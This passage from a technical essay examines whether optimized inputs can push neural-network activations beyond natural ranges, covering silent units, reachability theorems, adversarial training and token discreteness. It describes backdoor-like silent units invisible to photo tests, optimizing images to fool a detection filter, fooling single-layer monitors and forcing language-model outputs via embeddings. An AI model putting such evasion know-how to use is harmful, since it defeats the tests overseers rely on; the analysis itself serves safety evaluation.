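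The second construction uses the excess activation itself, so it needs no detector. Suppose that photographs never push a filter's response $v$ above 10, but an optimized image pushes it to 20. A unit that computes $\max(0,\, 5(v - 10))$ stays at zero for every photograph and reaches 50 for the optimized image. Geirhos and colleagues call these silent units. They added silent units to a ResNet-50 and gave the new filters a second component, unrelated to the original filters, that steers the search towards a picture they chose. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly the same optimized image. The network's accuracy didn't change, and its predictions stayed the same for all 5,878 NINCO photographs.

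*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another way to manipulate the images. The method made the image for ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian, and it preserved the network's accuracy better than an earlier method did.

Researchers added the silent units deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary training creates any. They do prove that a network can behave normally on every available photograph and still have a range of activations that only unnatural images reach. Standard activation maximization finds these activations easily, unlike the state that requires the factors of RSA-2048 to reach. A malicious developer could connect a silent unit to a wrong answer, and tests on photographs would not detect it.

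### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues prove a more general limit on what optimized images can explain. They treat a unit as a function $f$ from images to activations and assume a perfect search, which returns the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Someone then uses this information to predict the unit's activation on other images.

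A trivial strategy is to predict the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time, which is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no strategy can guarantee anything better. For every prediction rule and every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ that has the same two images and the same two activations, but for which the rule's largest error is at least

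$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and a unit's activation is 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. The activation might jump almost to 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly brighter than black, or it might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white. At mid-grey, the activation is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second, and we can't tell which case is true from the activations at black and white alone.

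The theorem covers neural networks in general, and even functions that only ever increase, like the two in this example. A companion theorem shows that we can't reliably tell from the extremes even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input, and some prediction is possible if we know that the function changes slowly enough.

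These are worst-case results, and people do better in practice. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, showed participants images optimized to activate a unit as strongly and as weakly as possible, then asked them which of two photographs activates the unit strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The optimized images therefore have something in common with the photographs that activate the same unit, which would be surprising if they were pure artefacts. But when the examples were photographs instead, participants were right 92 percent of the time. With only one example image, they were right 65 percent of the time for optimized images and 73 percent for photographs. The task was fairly easy, because one of the two photographs to choose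 between had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

The theorem means that a single maximum reveals little about which images activate a unit, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about which values the unit can reach, since it assumes that some image produces $f_{\max}$. Geirhos and colleagues also mention in passing that a continuous function takes every value between its minimum and its maximum. If we blend gradually from an image with a low activation to one with a high activation, the unit therefore passes through every value in between, apart from tiny gaps caused by the rounding of brightness levels. The optimized goldfish image in CaffeNet has an activation of 72.42, so images can also produce activations of 45, 50 or 60, all of which exceed the ImageNet record.

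### Images that stay close to photographs

If natural-looking images could produce the same extreme activations, the objection would be much weaker. Fel and colleagues tried to produce natural-looking images from modern networks with a method called MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). People recognize objects mainly by the phases. MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases, so high-frequency waves can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. During optimization, it also adds a little noise to the image and crops it at random.

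The images look more natural, but the activations are lower. On FlexiViT, full MACO reached a logit of about 5. Without the crops and the noise, it reached 11.7, but the images moved further from photographs of the same class, measured by activations in the network's intermediate layers. Fel and colleagues conclude that plausible images don't necessarily maximize the logit. In a test with 174 participants, MACO images helped people predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would activate a unit more. Images made with the method of *Feature Visualization* didn't help significantly more than no images.

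Görgün and colleagues found that MACO still produced repetitive, hard-to-interpret images for large networks. ResNet50 assigned only 29 percent of its own MACO images to the class they were optimized for, and 21 percent of those made with the *Feature Visualization* method. Another class can still get a higher logit than the target class, so an extreme activation doesn't always change the network's prediction.

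VITAL generates images by matching the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. For an output class, it records the activations that 50 photographs produce in several layers and sorts each channel's values from lowest to highest. It then adjusts an image until its sorted values match the average for the photographs. Sorting removes information about location, so the object can appear anywhere in the picture. But an image that repeats the same pattern everywhere has too many high values, and the method corrects this. ResNet50 assigned 99.9 percent of the VITAL images to the intended class.

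For 90 neurons inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues also compared the optimized images with the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate each neuron most strongly. VITAL images produced a higher activation than the photographs in about 56 percent of comparisons. The figure was only 31 percent for *Feature Visualization* and 26 percent for MACO, the two methods that do maximize activation.

This seems to contradict the earlier measurements, in which optimized images exceeded the best photograph for most units. Geirhos and colleagues also report a large gap in favour of optimized images in a ResNet-50, and their silent units depend on that gap. The difference probably comes from the settings. Görgün and colleagues ran both maximizing methods with MACO's noise and random crops, which greatly lowered activation in FlexiViT. Every search gives only a lower bound on the activation a unit can reach,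 so a weak result from a constrained search doesn't refute a strong one from a freer search. But the weak result does show that an image made by activation maximization can look thoroughly unnatural while the unit's activation stays within the range that natural images produce.

The results from FlexiViT suggest that the most extreme activations come from images that don't have the statistics of photographs. The lower activations that Wang and Ponce obtained with a photorealistic generator suggest the same. VITAL isn't designed to produce higher activations than the best photographs do, so its results don't establish an upper limit for natural-looking images.

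### Networks trained to resist adversarial examples

The noise also depends on how the network was trained. In adversarial training, the computer looks for a small change to each training image that makes the network's error as large as possible, and then trains the network on the changed image. If $L_\theta$ is the error of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the aim is to find

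$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks with and without this procedure and ran activation maximization on both, with no penalty, transformations or generator. In the standard network, the resulting images looked meaningless and often resembled the starting image. In the adversarially trained network, recognizable features such as stripes appeared. The same unit gave the same feature from different starting images, and the feature also appeared in the photographs that activated the unit most. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) goes further and generates realistic pictures simply by maximizing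 the class scores of one such network.

Maximizing an activation therefore does not always produce noise. The objective and the permitted images were the same for both networks, which differed only in their training.

Adversarial training also seems to reduce the excess. In an adversarially trained ResNet50, Geirhos and colleagues found that the activations from optimized images and from photographs were closer together than in a standard one, and that for some units the best photographs were slightly ahead. There is a simple reason to expect this. Suppose a unit's activation can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two images. Then for any image $x$ and any photograph $p$,

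$$a(x) \le a(p) + L\, \lVert x - p \rVert.$$

The smaller $L$ is, the further an image must be from every photograph to exceed all of their activations by a given amount. Adversarial training penalizes large responses to small changes in the image, which tends to make $L$ smaller.

Adversarial training doesn't eliminate unnatural images, however. The detector that Geirhos and colleagues trained on Inception-V1's images still distinguished the adversarially trained network's optimized images from photographs with 99.19 percent accuracy. Silent units also still worked, although they now responded to a few photographs, and the network's accuracy fell from 63.9 to 63.8 percent.

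Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for a different kind of unnatural image. They started from an image that strongly activates an output unit and searched for others that keep the unit active but differ from the first as much as possible, either in their pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer. They then had people and other networks classify the images. When the search changed the pixels, images from an adversarially trained network were easier to recognize than images from a standard one. When it changed the activations of deep layers, this advantage shrank. Adversarial training thus brings a network closer to human perception at the pixel level, but much less so in its later layers.

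### Ordinary use and deliberate attacks

The objection is right about ordinary use. People rarely give a photo app images like these, and the evidence from Inception-V1 suggests that they activate their target through different pathways in the network than photographs do. An engineer who wants to know how strongly a unit will respond to customers' pictures should measure it on a large sample of those pictures and ignore the highest activation found by optimization. The silent units are an extreme example, because optimized images activate them strongly but the images in ordinary use don't activate them at all.

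The objection fails if an adversary can choose every pixel, because the later layers work only from the activations, whether or not the image looks natural. Such an adversary can produce the activations that a tester would dismiss as artefacts.

Many real situations fall in between. If the adversary can only put objects in front of a camera, the image has to work from different angles and distances, so a search with random transformations gives a better estimate of the reachable neuron states than an unconstrained search. A defender can also restrict the inputs. A small classifier can recognize optimized images with more than 99 percent accuracy, so a system could run one on every upload and reject images that don't look like photographs.

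That accuracy, though, comes from images that nobody had designed to fool the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues varied the optimization method and found that the detector remained just as accurate, but they didn't optimize images against it. An adversary who knows the filter could do so by maximizing

$$a(x) + \mu \log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the filter assigns to $x$ being a photograph and $\mu$ sets how much this counts. The filter is itself a neural network, so gradient ascent works on it too, and adversarial examples show how easily small changes can mislead such classifiers. Passing the filter would probably cost some activation, as the constraints on FlexiViT did. To find out how much protection the filter gives, a tester would have to run this combined search and check whether the images that pass still exceed the natural range.

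## From one neuron at its maximum to the state of a whole layer

An activation ratio describes one unit, but people who edit a network's activations usually change many units at once. The argument from optimized images therefore depends on its third step, that what holds for single units also holds for joint states. This is true in a weak sense, because an image that drives one unit beyond its natural range also gives every other unit in the layer some value, so images can reach at least one joint state outside the natural range. But a tester who wants to combine unit values freely needs images that produce those combinations.

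### Three units that depend on two pixels

Suppose an image consists of two pixels with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and a layer has three units:

$$a = x_1, \qquad b = x_2, \qquad c = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

Each unit can take every value from 0 to 1, so the conceivable combinations fill a cube. But $a$ and $b$ give the values of both pixels, which determine $c$. The reachable joint states are therefore the points $(x_1,\, x_2,\, \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1))$, which form a sheet with one fold. A sheet has no volume, so a state picked at random from the cube is unreachable with probability 1.

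One unreachable state is (0, 0, 1). Unit $c$ reaches 1 only when both pixels are white, and then $a$ and $b$ are 1 as well. To find out how close an image can come, we minimize the squared distance

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 + (1 - c)^2.$$

If the two brightness values add up to 1 or less, $c$ is 0 and the result is at least 1. If they add up to some $s$ above 1, the result is at least $s^2/2 + (2 - s)^2$, which never falls below 4/3. The nearest reachable state is therefore (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1, so the image that comes closest to a state with $c$ fully active doesn't activate $c$ at all.

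Trying to activate all three units together would not expose this gap, because a white image produces (1, 1, 1). Unit $c$ can never exceed $a$ or $b$, and many other combinations, such as (1, 1, 0), are also impossible. Because $a$ and $b$ determine $c$, no image can raise $c$ without changing $a$ or $b$, but someone with access to the network's internals can easily do so.

In this small example, if a state counts as reachable when some image produces a state within 0.05 of it, about 11 percent of the cube is reachable. In a layer with thousands more units than the image has pixels, the same tolerance makes a far smaller share of states reachable, because the match has to be close in all the extra dimensions at once.

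### Layers wider than the image

The sheet has two dimensions because the image consists of two numbers. The same limit applies to real networks. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced Inception-V1, whose input image has 150,528 numbers and whose first layer has 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 units. The reachable states of that layer have at most 150,528 dimensions in a space of 802,816, so almost every joint state is unreachable.

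This needs a proof, because some continuous curves pass through every point of a square. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that networks built from weighted sums and common nonlinearities can't fill a space with more dimensions than their input in this way. They were studying image generators, which turn a short code into a large picture, but their lemma applies equally to a layer that turns an image into a larger set of activations. A ReLU network, for example, divides the possible images into finitely many regions, and within each region every unit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Weighted sums can't add dimensions, so the activations from each region have no volume in the larger space, and finitely many sets without volume have no volume together.

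Stored images are limited in number, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) also notes, so exact matches are rare in a layer of any width. The dimension argument implies that finer brightness levels wouldn't help.

It also gives an idea of how large the misses are. Before the ReLU, the first layer of Inception-V1 is linear. It moves across the image two pixels at a time, so each of its positions brings in only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 new pixel values, from which it computes 64 activations. An image can therefore control at most 12/64, or 18.75 percent, of the layer's dimensions. Suppose we start from a reachable state and move some distance in a random direction. The best possible change to the image can account for only about 18.75 percent of the squared distance, which leaves

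$$\sqrt{1 - 0.1875} \approx 0.90$$

of the distance uncovered. A random edit to this layer thus stays about 90 percent as far from the nearest reachable state as it was from the starting point.

The fact that almost all states are unreachable is only weak evidence about the states that testers choose, because edits in safety tests are rarely random. Many steering vectors are differences between activations that the model produced on real inputs. In a linear layer with no limits on brightness, adding such a difference to a reachable state always gives another reachable state. Deeper layers aren't linear, so this isn't guaranteed there, but these edits may still end up much closer to reachable states than random ones do.

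Later layers are often narrower than the image, but most of their joint states can still be unreachable, because a layer's reachable states can't have more independent dimensions than the narrowest stage before it. The last convolutional module of Inception-V1 has 50,176 units, a third as many as the image has numbers, but the network computes them all from an earlier stage with 40,768 units. Almost all of their joint states are therefore unreachable too. The network then averages the module's output into a vector of 1,024 numbers, from which it calculates 1,000 class scores. Each of these last two stages is narrower than everything before it, so the dimension argument doesn't rule out any of their states.

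Other constraints may still put some states out of reach. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a simple example with equally many inputs and outputs. ReLU units are never negative, so if every weight from a layer of them to some output is positive, that output can never fall below its constant term. The network then misses every state in which the output is below that value, which is a much larger gap than the space around a thin sheet.

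### Joint control in experiments

*Feature Visualization* describes an early attempt to control units together. It optimizes one image for two neurons at once, and also moves gradually from one channel's objective to another's by maximizing

$$(1 - t)\, a(x) + t\, b(x)$$

for values of $t$ between 0 and 1. The results are pictures that blend two features. They come without activation values, so they don't show whether both units respond as strongly together as they do separately. Even a high total would leave this open. In the toy network whose two units are never active together, the sum is highest when one unit is at its maximum and the other is at zero. And two units are very few, since hundreds of directions interact in a real layer, as *Feature Visualization* acknowledges.

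To control a whole layer, a researcher can specify a target state $h$ and search for the image that minimizes

$$\lVert f_l(x) - h \rVert^2.$$

In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) ran 100 ImageNet photographs through a close copy of AlexNet and recorded the state after each of its 20 processing steps. They then tried to reconstruct an image from each state, starting from noise and penalizing roughness. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction's state and the recorded state, divided by the average distance between the states of two different photographs.

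With the penalty that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose for each step, the average error was between 10 and 26 percent for the inner steps and 8.5 percent for the 1,000 class scores. Reconstructions from early layers were almost copies of the photograph. Those from the last layers contained similar parts in different places, and sometimes several copies of the object. With a much weaker penalty, the states still matched very well, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

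The original photograph produces the target exactly, so the remaining error comes from the search and its penalty, not from a limit on what images can reach. So if a similar search came within 20 percent of a target that nobody had ever produced with an image, the gap would not show that the target is unreachable.

### Imitating another image's state

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered one photograph, the source, so that a chosen layer of CaffeNet entered a state similar to the one produced by another photograph, the guide. They searched for the image whose state was closest to the guide's while changing each colour value in the source by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limit kept the altered source looking almost the same to a person.

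In a late layer with 4,096 units, the search left an average of 12 percent of the distance between the two states. In an early layer with 186,624 units, it left 66 percent. When the researchers allowed changes of up to 25, these figures fell to 5 and 45 percent. In a test with 100 random pairs, matched at the late layer, CaffeNet assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 cases and to the source's class in none.

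The limit on pixel changes, perhaps together with the search itself, is a more likely cause of the difference between the layers than their width. The early layer has more units than the image has numbers (154,587 in CaffeNet), but the guide's state is reachable in every layer, so the dimension argument can't explain why the search fell short. Width is also a poor predictor of how hard a layer is to match in these results. A stage with only 43,264 units was as hard to match as the one with 186,624, and Sabour and colleagues came closer to the guide in a deeper layer with 64,896.

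The imitations resembled natural states in their nearest neighbours as well as in their distance to the guide. In 71 percent of the CaffeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images' late-layer states. An image that no camera would produce can therefore put a late layer into an ordinary state. The images that Geirhos and colleagues studied, by contrast, put the middle layers of Inception-V1 into states unlike those of photographs of the same class.

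The network as a whole is still in an unusual state. Sabour and colleagues compared which units were active for the source and for its altered version. Among units active for at least one of the two images, 78 percent in the first convolutional layer were active for both, compared with only 12 percent in the late layer. So the early layers still respond largely as they do to the source, while the late layer responds almost as it does to the guide. Ordinary photographs probably never produce this combination, but a monitor that checks only one layer could miss it because each layer looks fairly normal by itself.

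This degree of control doesn't depend on training. In a CaffeNet with random orthogonal weights, the distance remaining in the late layer was again 12 percent. The simple addition of small effects explains the overshoot in a linear unit, but it doesn't explain this control. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the resulting images never removed more than about a fifth of the distance. The method often needed visible changes for handwritten characters and low-resolution images, and it often failed at the late layer of a network fine-tuned on photographic styles.

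These imitations are compatible with evidence that late activations retain a lot of information about the image. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from activations, and it recovered colours and rough outlines even from the predicted class probabilities. Such a network learns which natural image usually accompanies a state. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) notes that imitation requires adversarial noise, which is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

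Imitation also works in vision transformers, a newer architecture. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) shows that a search can match the vector of 512 or 768 numbers in which the model summarizes a chosen image, starting from visually very different photographs or even random images.

Reconstruction and imitation are limited evidence for the third step because both aim at a state that some image already produces. They show that many images lead to nearly the same state and that gradient search can find them, but not that images can produce new combinations of unit values. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) goes somewhat further by adjusting images to match the vectors of arbitrary texts, in models that represent text and images in a common space. There may be no image that produces exactly a given sentence's vector, so success is better evidence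 of free control, though only over a model's short summary vector.

A more direct test would start from a photograph's state and raise, say, ten units to values that optimized images can produce in each of them separately. Researchers would then search for an image that produces this new state, do the same for the original state, and compare how close each search gets to its target. If the distances were similar, the units could probably take these values together. A much larger distance for the new state would suggest a constraint on combining them, though a weak search could also explain the difference.

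### Networks in which every state has an input

For some architectures, a proof can settle the question without a search. Jiang and Haghtalab ask when a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has an input that produces it. A network whose weights are all zero isn't surjective, so they look for architectures that are "almost always" surjective. In these, for all weights except a set of zero volume, inputs can produce every output except perhaps a set of zero volume. Training is very unlikely to end on one of the exceptional weight settings.

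Their main result concerns the way current transformers arrange their layers. Each part of the network reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its result back to the stream:

$$g(x) = x + f(N(x)).$$

Here $N$ is the normalization, which rescales a vector to a roughly fixed length, and $f$ can be any continuous function, such as an attention layer or an MLP (a small network that processes each token position separately). Jiang and Haghtalab prove that $g$ is surjective for every such $f$.

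The proof takes only a few steps. Because $N(x)$ has limited length and $f$ is continuous, the added part $f(N(x))$ can't be longer than some number $M$. To produce a target $y$, we need an $x$ with $x + f(N(x)) = y$, or equivalently

$$x = y - f(N(x)).$$

The right-hand side always lies within $M$ of $y$, so it maps the ball of radius $M$ around $y$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. That point solves the equation, so it is an input that produces $y$.

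The result is easy to picture with a single number. Take $g(x) = x + 5\sin x$, where the sine term always stays between $-5$ and $5$. $g$ is at most 100 at $x = 95$ and at least 100 at $x = 105$, so, because it is continuous, it must equal 100 somewhere in that range. The same reasoning works for any other target.

A chain of surjective maps is itself surjective, so the result extends to whole transformers. For every layer, any joint state of the residual stream, across all token positions, comes from some set of input vectors. The dimension argument doesn't interfere, because the residual stream has the same width in every layer. The other results show how much depends on the architecture:

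| Network or component | Are all outputs reachable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with normalization before each part | Yes | The input passes through, plus a bounded change |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always | A signed count of solutions is never zero |
| Standard attention alone | Not in general | A vector can lose its influence as it grows |
| Two-layer ReLU or GeLU network alone | Not in general | An output can have a lower limit |
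| Image generator that removes noise in fixed steps | Almost always, from the starting noise | Each step adds a bounded change |

The proof for retention uses degree theory, which counts each solution of an equation as plus or minus one and adds these up. The total stays the same as the equation changes gradually, provided no solution crosses the edge of the region under study. Jiang and Haghtalab gradually change a difficult equation into one whose total they can show is odd. An odd total can't be zero, so the difficult equation has at least one solution.

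### What the theorems leave out

The result for transformers covers the residual stream, but many experiments edit MLP neurons or sparse autoencoder latents. An MLP's hidden layer usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions at each position, and a sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents still. Both compute their values from the residual stream, so by the dimension argument, almost all combinations of neuron or latent values are unreachable, even if every residual stream state is reachable. The theorem also covers only one layer at a time. An attacker who chooses input vectors to produce a certain state in layer 10 can't independently choose the states in layer 20.

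Most of the vision measurements come from networks that the theorem doesn't cover. The convolutional networks that Xiao and Kreiman tested either have no residual connections or don't use a normalization that limits the length of its output. Vision transformers come closer to meeting its conditions. ViT-B/16 uses weighted sums to convert the 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 pixel values in each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. If pixel values had no limits, an attacker could generally set these vectors to anything. But real pixels have a minimum and a maximum, so the vectors stay within a bounded region and the proof doesn't apply.

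For language models, the proof assumes that the attacker can set the embeddings freely, so Jiang and Haghtalab state that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts. A user can only choose among the vectors of existing tokens, so surjectivity is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' proof that prompts generally can't reach exact steered states. The surjectivity proof also relies on a bound that limits users. All the layers together can move a position's vector by at most some fixed distance $C$, so every state that a prompt produces lies within $C$ of one of the model's ordinary input vectors. A long enough steering vector must leave this region, although $C$ may be so large that the limit hardly matters in practice.

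Even free embeddings don't give control over everything that a model produces in sequence. Jiang and Haghtalab consider a model that computes an output vector $b_1$, receives it back as its next input, and then computes $b_2$. Since the network moves a vector by at most $C$,

$$\lVert b_2 - b_1 \rVert \le C.$$

The attacker can choose either vector freely but not both, so this two-step process is never surjective. This is an idealized case, because real language models feed back the embedding of a chosen token instead of the output vector. It still shows that being able to reach every vector at each step separately does not guarantee reaching every combination across steps, just as the three units can each cover their range without covering the cube.

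### Why an input that exists may be hard to find

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution but gives no practical way to find one. The obvious method is to guess $x$, calculate $y - f(N(x))$, use the result as the next guess and repeat. The equation $x + 5\sin x = 100$ has three solutions, near 95.4, 96.7 and 100.4, but if a guess is slightly off any of them, the next guess is further away, so the method doesn't settle on a solution. Because $x$ is a single number here, we can instead find a solution by repeatedly halving the interval between 95 and 105. When $x$ consists of thousands of numbers, no comparably simple method works in general with a feasible amount of computation.

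Deciding whether a network is surjective can be hard too. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with two layers and a single output. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They also show that the problem is the reverse of a basic verification task, proving that a network's output always stays within a given range, so that task is correspondingly hard.

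Such results concern the worst case, so they don't guarantee that any particular network is secure. Jiang and Haghtalab stress that an attacker needs to succeed only on some harmful targets, and they take the many known jailbreaks as a sign that computation is rarely the obstacle in practice. Their experiment supports this for free embeddings. They chose 45 sequences of words for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Twenty were sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 were strings of up to 50 random words. For each sequence, they searched for input vectors that would make the final layer produce the right words at successive positions.

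This search is easier because the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. Jiang and Haghtalab could therefore find one input vector, keep it fixed and move on to the next. Each vector took 200 steps of gradient descent and about ten seconds, and the search succeeded for all 45 sequences. The outputs only had to decode to the right words, which is a looser requirement than matching an arbitrary internal state exactly.

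The attacker also has to know what output to aim for. They learn nothing new by forcing a model to output a text they already have. But a known opening such as "Sure, the answer is" can be enough to make the model continue with information the attacker didn't have. Jiang and Haghtalab warn that for a robot, knowing the target may be all the attacker needs, because a known movement can do damage.

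The vectors that the GPT-2 search found need not correspond to any token, so the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could have the same effect.

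## How text inputs differ from image inputs

The fourth step of the argument from optimized images is that what holds for images also holds for text. Most of the vision experiments fed pixels to a convolutional network, while a chatbot feeds tokens to a transformer. Some obstacles to applying the results to chatbots come from tokens and would remain in any architecture, while others come from the transformer and apply to images as well. Language models that also accept images help distinguish the two kinds of obstacle, because both types of input pass through the same layers.

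### Why tokens can't change gradually

Gradient ascent relies on slight changes, whose effects the gradient predicts well. But the smallest change to a prompt of fixed length is to replace one token with another. If $e$ is the current token's embedding, $e'$ is the replacement's and $g$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding, the predicted change is

$$g \cdot (e' - e).$$

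This prediction is reliable only if $e'$ is close to $e$, but different tokens usually have embeddings that are far apart. *GPT Understands, Too* (2021), a paper on training continuous prompts for language models, argues that training leaves the word embeddings "highly discrete", so an optimizer that explores only a small neighbourhood easily gets stuck.

One way to search over text inputs is to let the embeddings vary freely and then replace each optimized vector with the nearest token. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) defines this second step, called projection, as choosing the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. But projection often loses the high activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, note that a neuron's activation can be low after projection even if the optimized embedding activated it strongly.

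A simple case shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a model's 50,000 token embeddings are random vectors of length 1 with 5,120 coordinates, and a unit computes the dot product of the embedding with a fixed vector $g$, also of length 1. Among all vectors of length 1, $g$ itself gives the highest activation, which is 1. The tokens' activations have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5120}$, or about 0.014, and the highest of the 50,000 is typically about 0.06. Projection picks the token with this highest activation and still loses 94 percent of the activation $g$ gives. Real embeddings aren't random, and training adapts a model to the tokens it sees, so the loss may often be smaller.

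Rounding an image to the brightness levels that a file can store changes the activation far less. In the linear unit with 10,000 pixels, where the best image gives an activation of 50, rounding each pixel to the nearest of 256 levels changes the activation by at most 0.2.

In a deep network, the token nearest to an optimized embedding may not be the best available one, because a small difference between two vectors can have a large effect in later layers. The useful part of an optimized embedding may also be smaller than the gap between tokens. *EmbedGrad* (2025), a paper on tuning prompts as embeddings, describes vectors that blend "analyze" with nuances of "evaluate". Projection replaces such a blend with an ordinary token and discards the adjustment. The effect of each token also depends on the others in the prompt, so a vector that was optimal alongside other optimized vectors may do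 little once projection has changed them too.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) avoids part of the problem by projecting onto real tokens at every step instead of only at the end. The method keeps a continuous vector for each position, but calculates the gradient at the nearest real tokens and applies it to the continuous vectors. The prompt changes when enough small steps bring a vector closer to a different token. The search therefore never uses activations that only impossible inputs produce, although each change of token is still a jump. Later methods search among the tokens directly.

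### Counting prompts and images

Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts with Pythia-12B, a language model whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{12}$, or about $2 \times 10^{56}$, such prompts. Each coordinate of a residual-stream state can be positive or negative, so there are $2^{5120}$, or about $10^{1541}$, possible sign patterns. At any one position, 12-token prompts can produce only a tiny fraction of these patterns. Prompts would have to be about 328 tokens long for there to be as many prompts as patterns.

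The number of possible prompts also limits how close they can come to a target. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the share of all directions within an angle $\theta$ of a given one is at most about $(\sin\theta)^{d-1}$, which is tiny when $d$ is 5,120 unless $\theta$ is close to 90 degrees. Multiplying this share by the number of prompts gives an upper limit on the share of directions the prompts can cover, however their states are arranged. For almost all directions, no 12-token prompt produces a state within about 77 degrees. For comparison, two random directions are typically about 90 degrees apart. For 328-token prompts, the limit falls to about 30 degrees. Mishra and colleagues call the regions of activation space that no prompt reaches "holes", and for short prompts the holes make up nearly the whole space.

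These limits concern randomly chosen targets, and we can infer much less from them about a single neuron. There are enough 12-token prompts to produce, in principle, every combination of signs for up to 187 units. Counting prompts therefore can't show how strongly a prompt can activate one unit, or which of a few dozen units it can activate together. Longer prompts loosen the limits further, and current models accept many thousands of tokens. But having enough prompts doesn't guarantee that they reach the right states, because many prompts may produce similar states.

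There are about $10^{362{,}500}$ different colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 levels per colour channel. There are about as many different prompts of 77,000 tokens, so these images don't outnumber the possible prompts for a model that can process that many tokens.

Images are easier to search than text mainly because they are more densely packed. An image has about 300,000 neighbours that differ from it by one brightness level in one colour value, and a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 that differ from it in one token. Changing a colour value by one level barely changes the activations, and the effects of many such changes roughly add up, so a single gradient calculation shows how to change all 150,528 values at once. But replacing one token can change the meaning of the whole prompt, and the effects of two replacements may not add up at all. To find out what a replacement does,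 one usually has to run the model on the new prompt.

The discreteness of text is mainly a reason to expect searches to find less, though it also limits which joint neuron states short prompts can produce. It doesn't show that single neurons in language models stay within their natural range.

### The ceiling that normalization sets

Transformers also differ from many convolutional networks in a way that has nothing to do with tokens, because most current ones normalize the residual stream before each layer reads it. In layer normalization, as Jiang and Haghtalab define it, the network subtracts the average of the vector's $d$ coordinates, rescales the result to length $\sqrt{d}$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds another learned number:

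$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\; \gamma \odot u + \beta, \qquad u = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert}.$$

Here $\odot$ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and $u$ always has length 1. A neuron in the next MLP computes a weighted sum of these coordinates, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$z = w \cdot \mathrm{LN}(x) + b = \sqrt{d}\,(\gamma \odot w) \cdot u + w \cdot \beta + b.$$

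The dot product of a vector with $u$ can't exceed that vector's own length, so

$$z \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert \gamma \odot w \rVert + w \cdot \beta + b.$$

With $d = 5{,}120$ and $\lVert \gamma \odot w \rVert = 1$, the ceiling is about 72 plus the constants. For positive inputs, common activation functions such as ReLU and GeLU never output more than the input, so if the ceiling is positive, it also applies to the neuron's activation. Many recent language models compute a neuron's value by multiplying two such weighted sums. The ceiling is then the product of the two sums' ceilings, or about 5,120 if both sums have weights of norm 1 and no constants.

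Many of these models also use a simpler normalization called RMSNorm. *The Unseen Bias* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives its formula, which does not subtract the average. The vector's length is still at most $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned scaling, so the same derivation applies.

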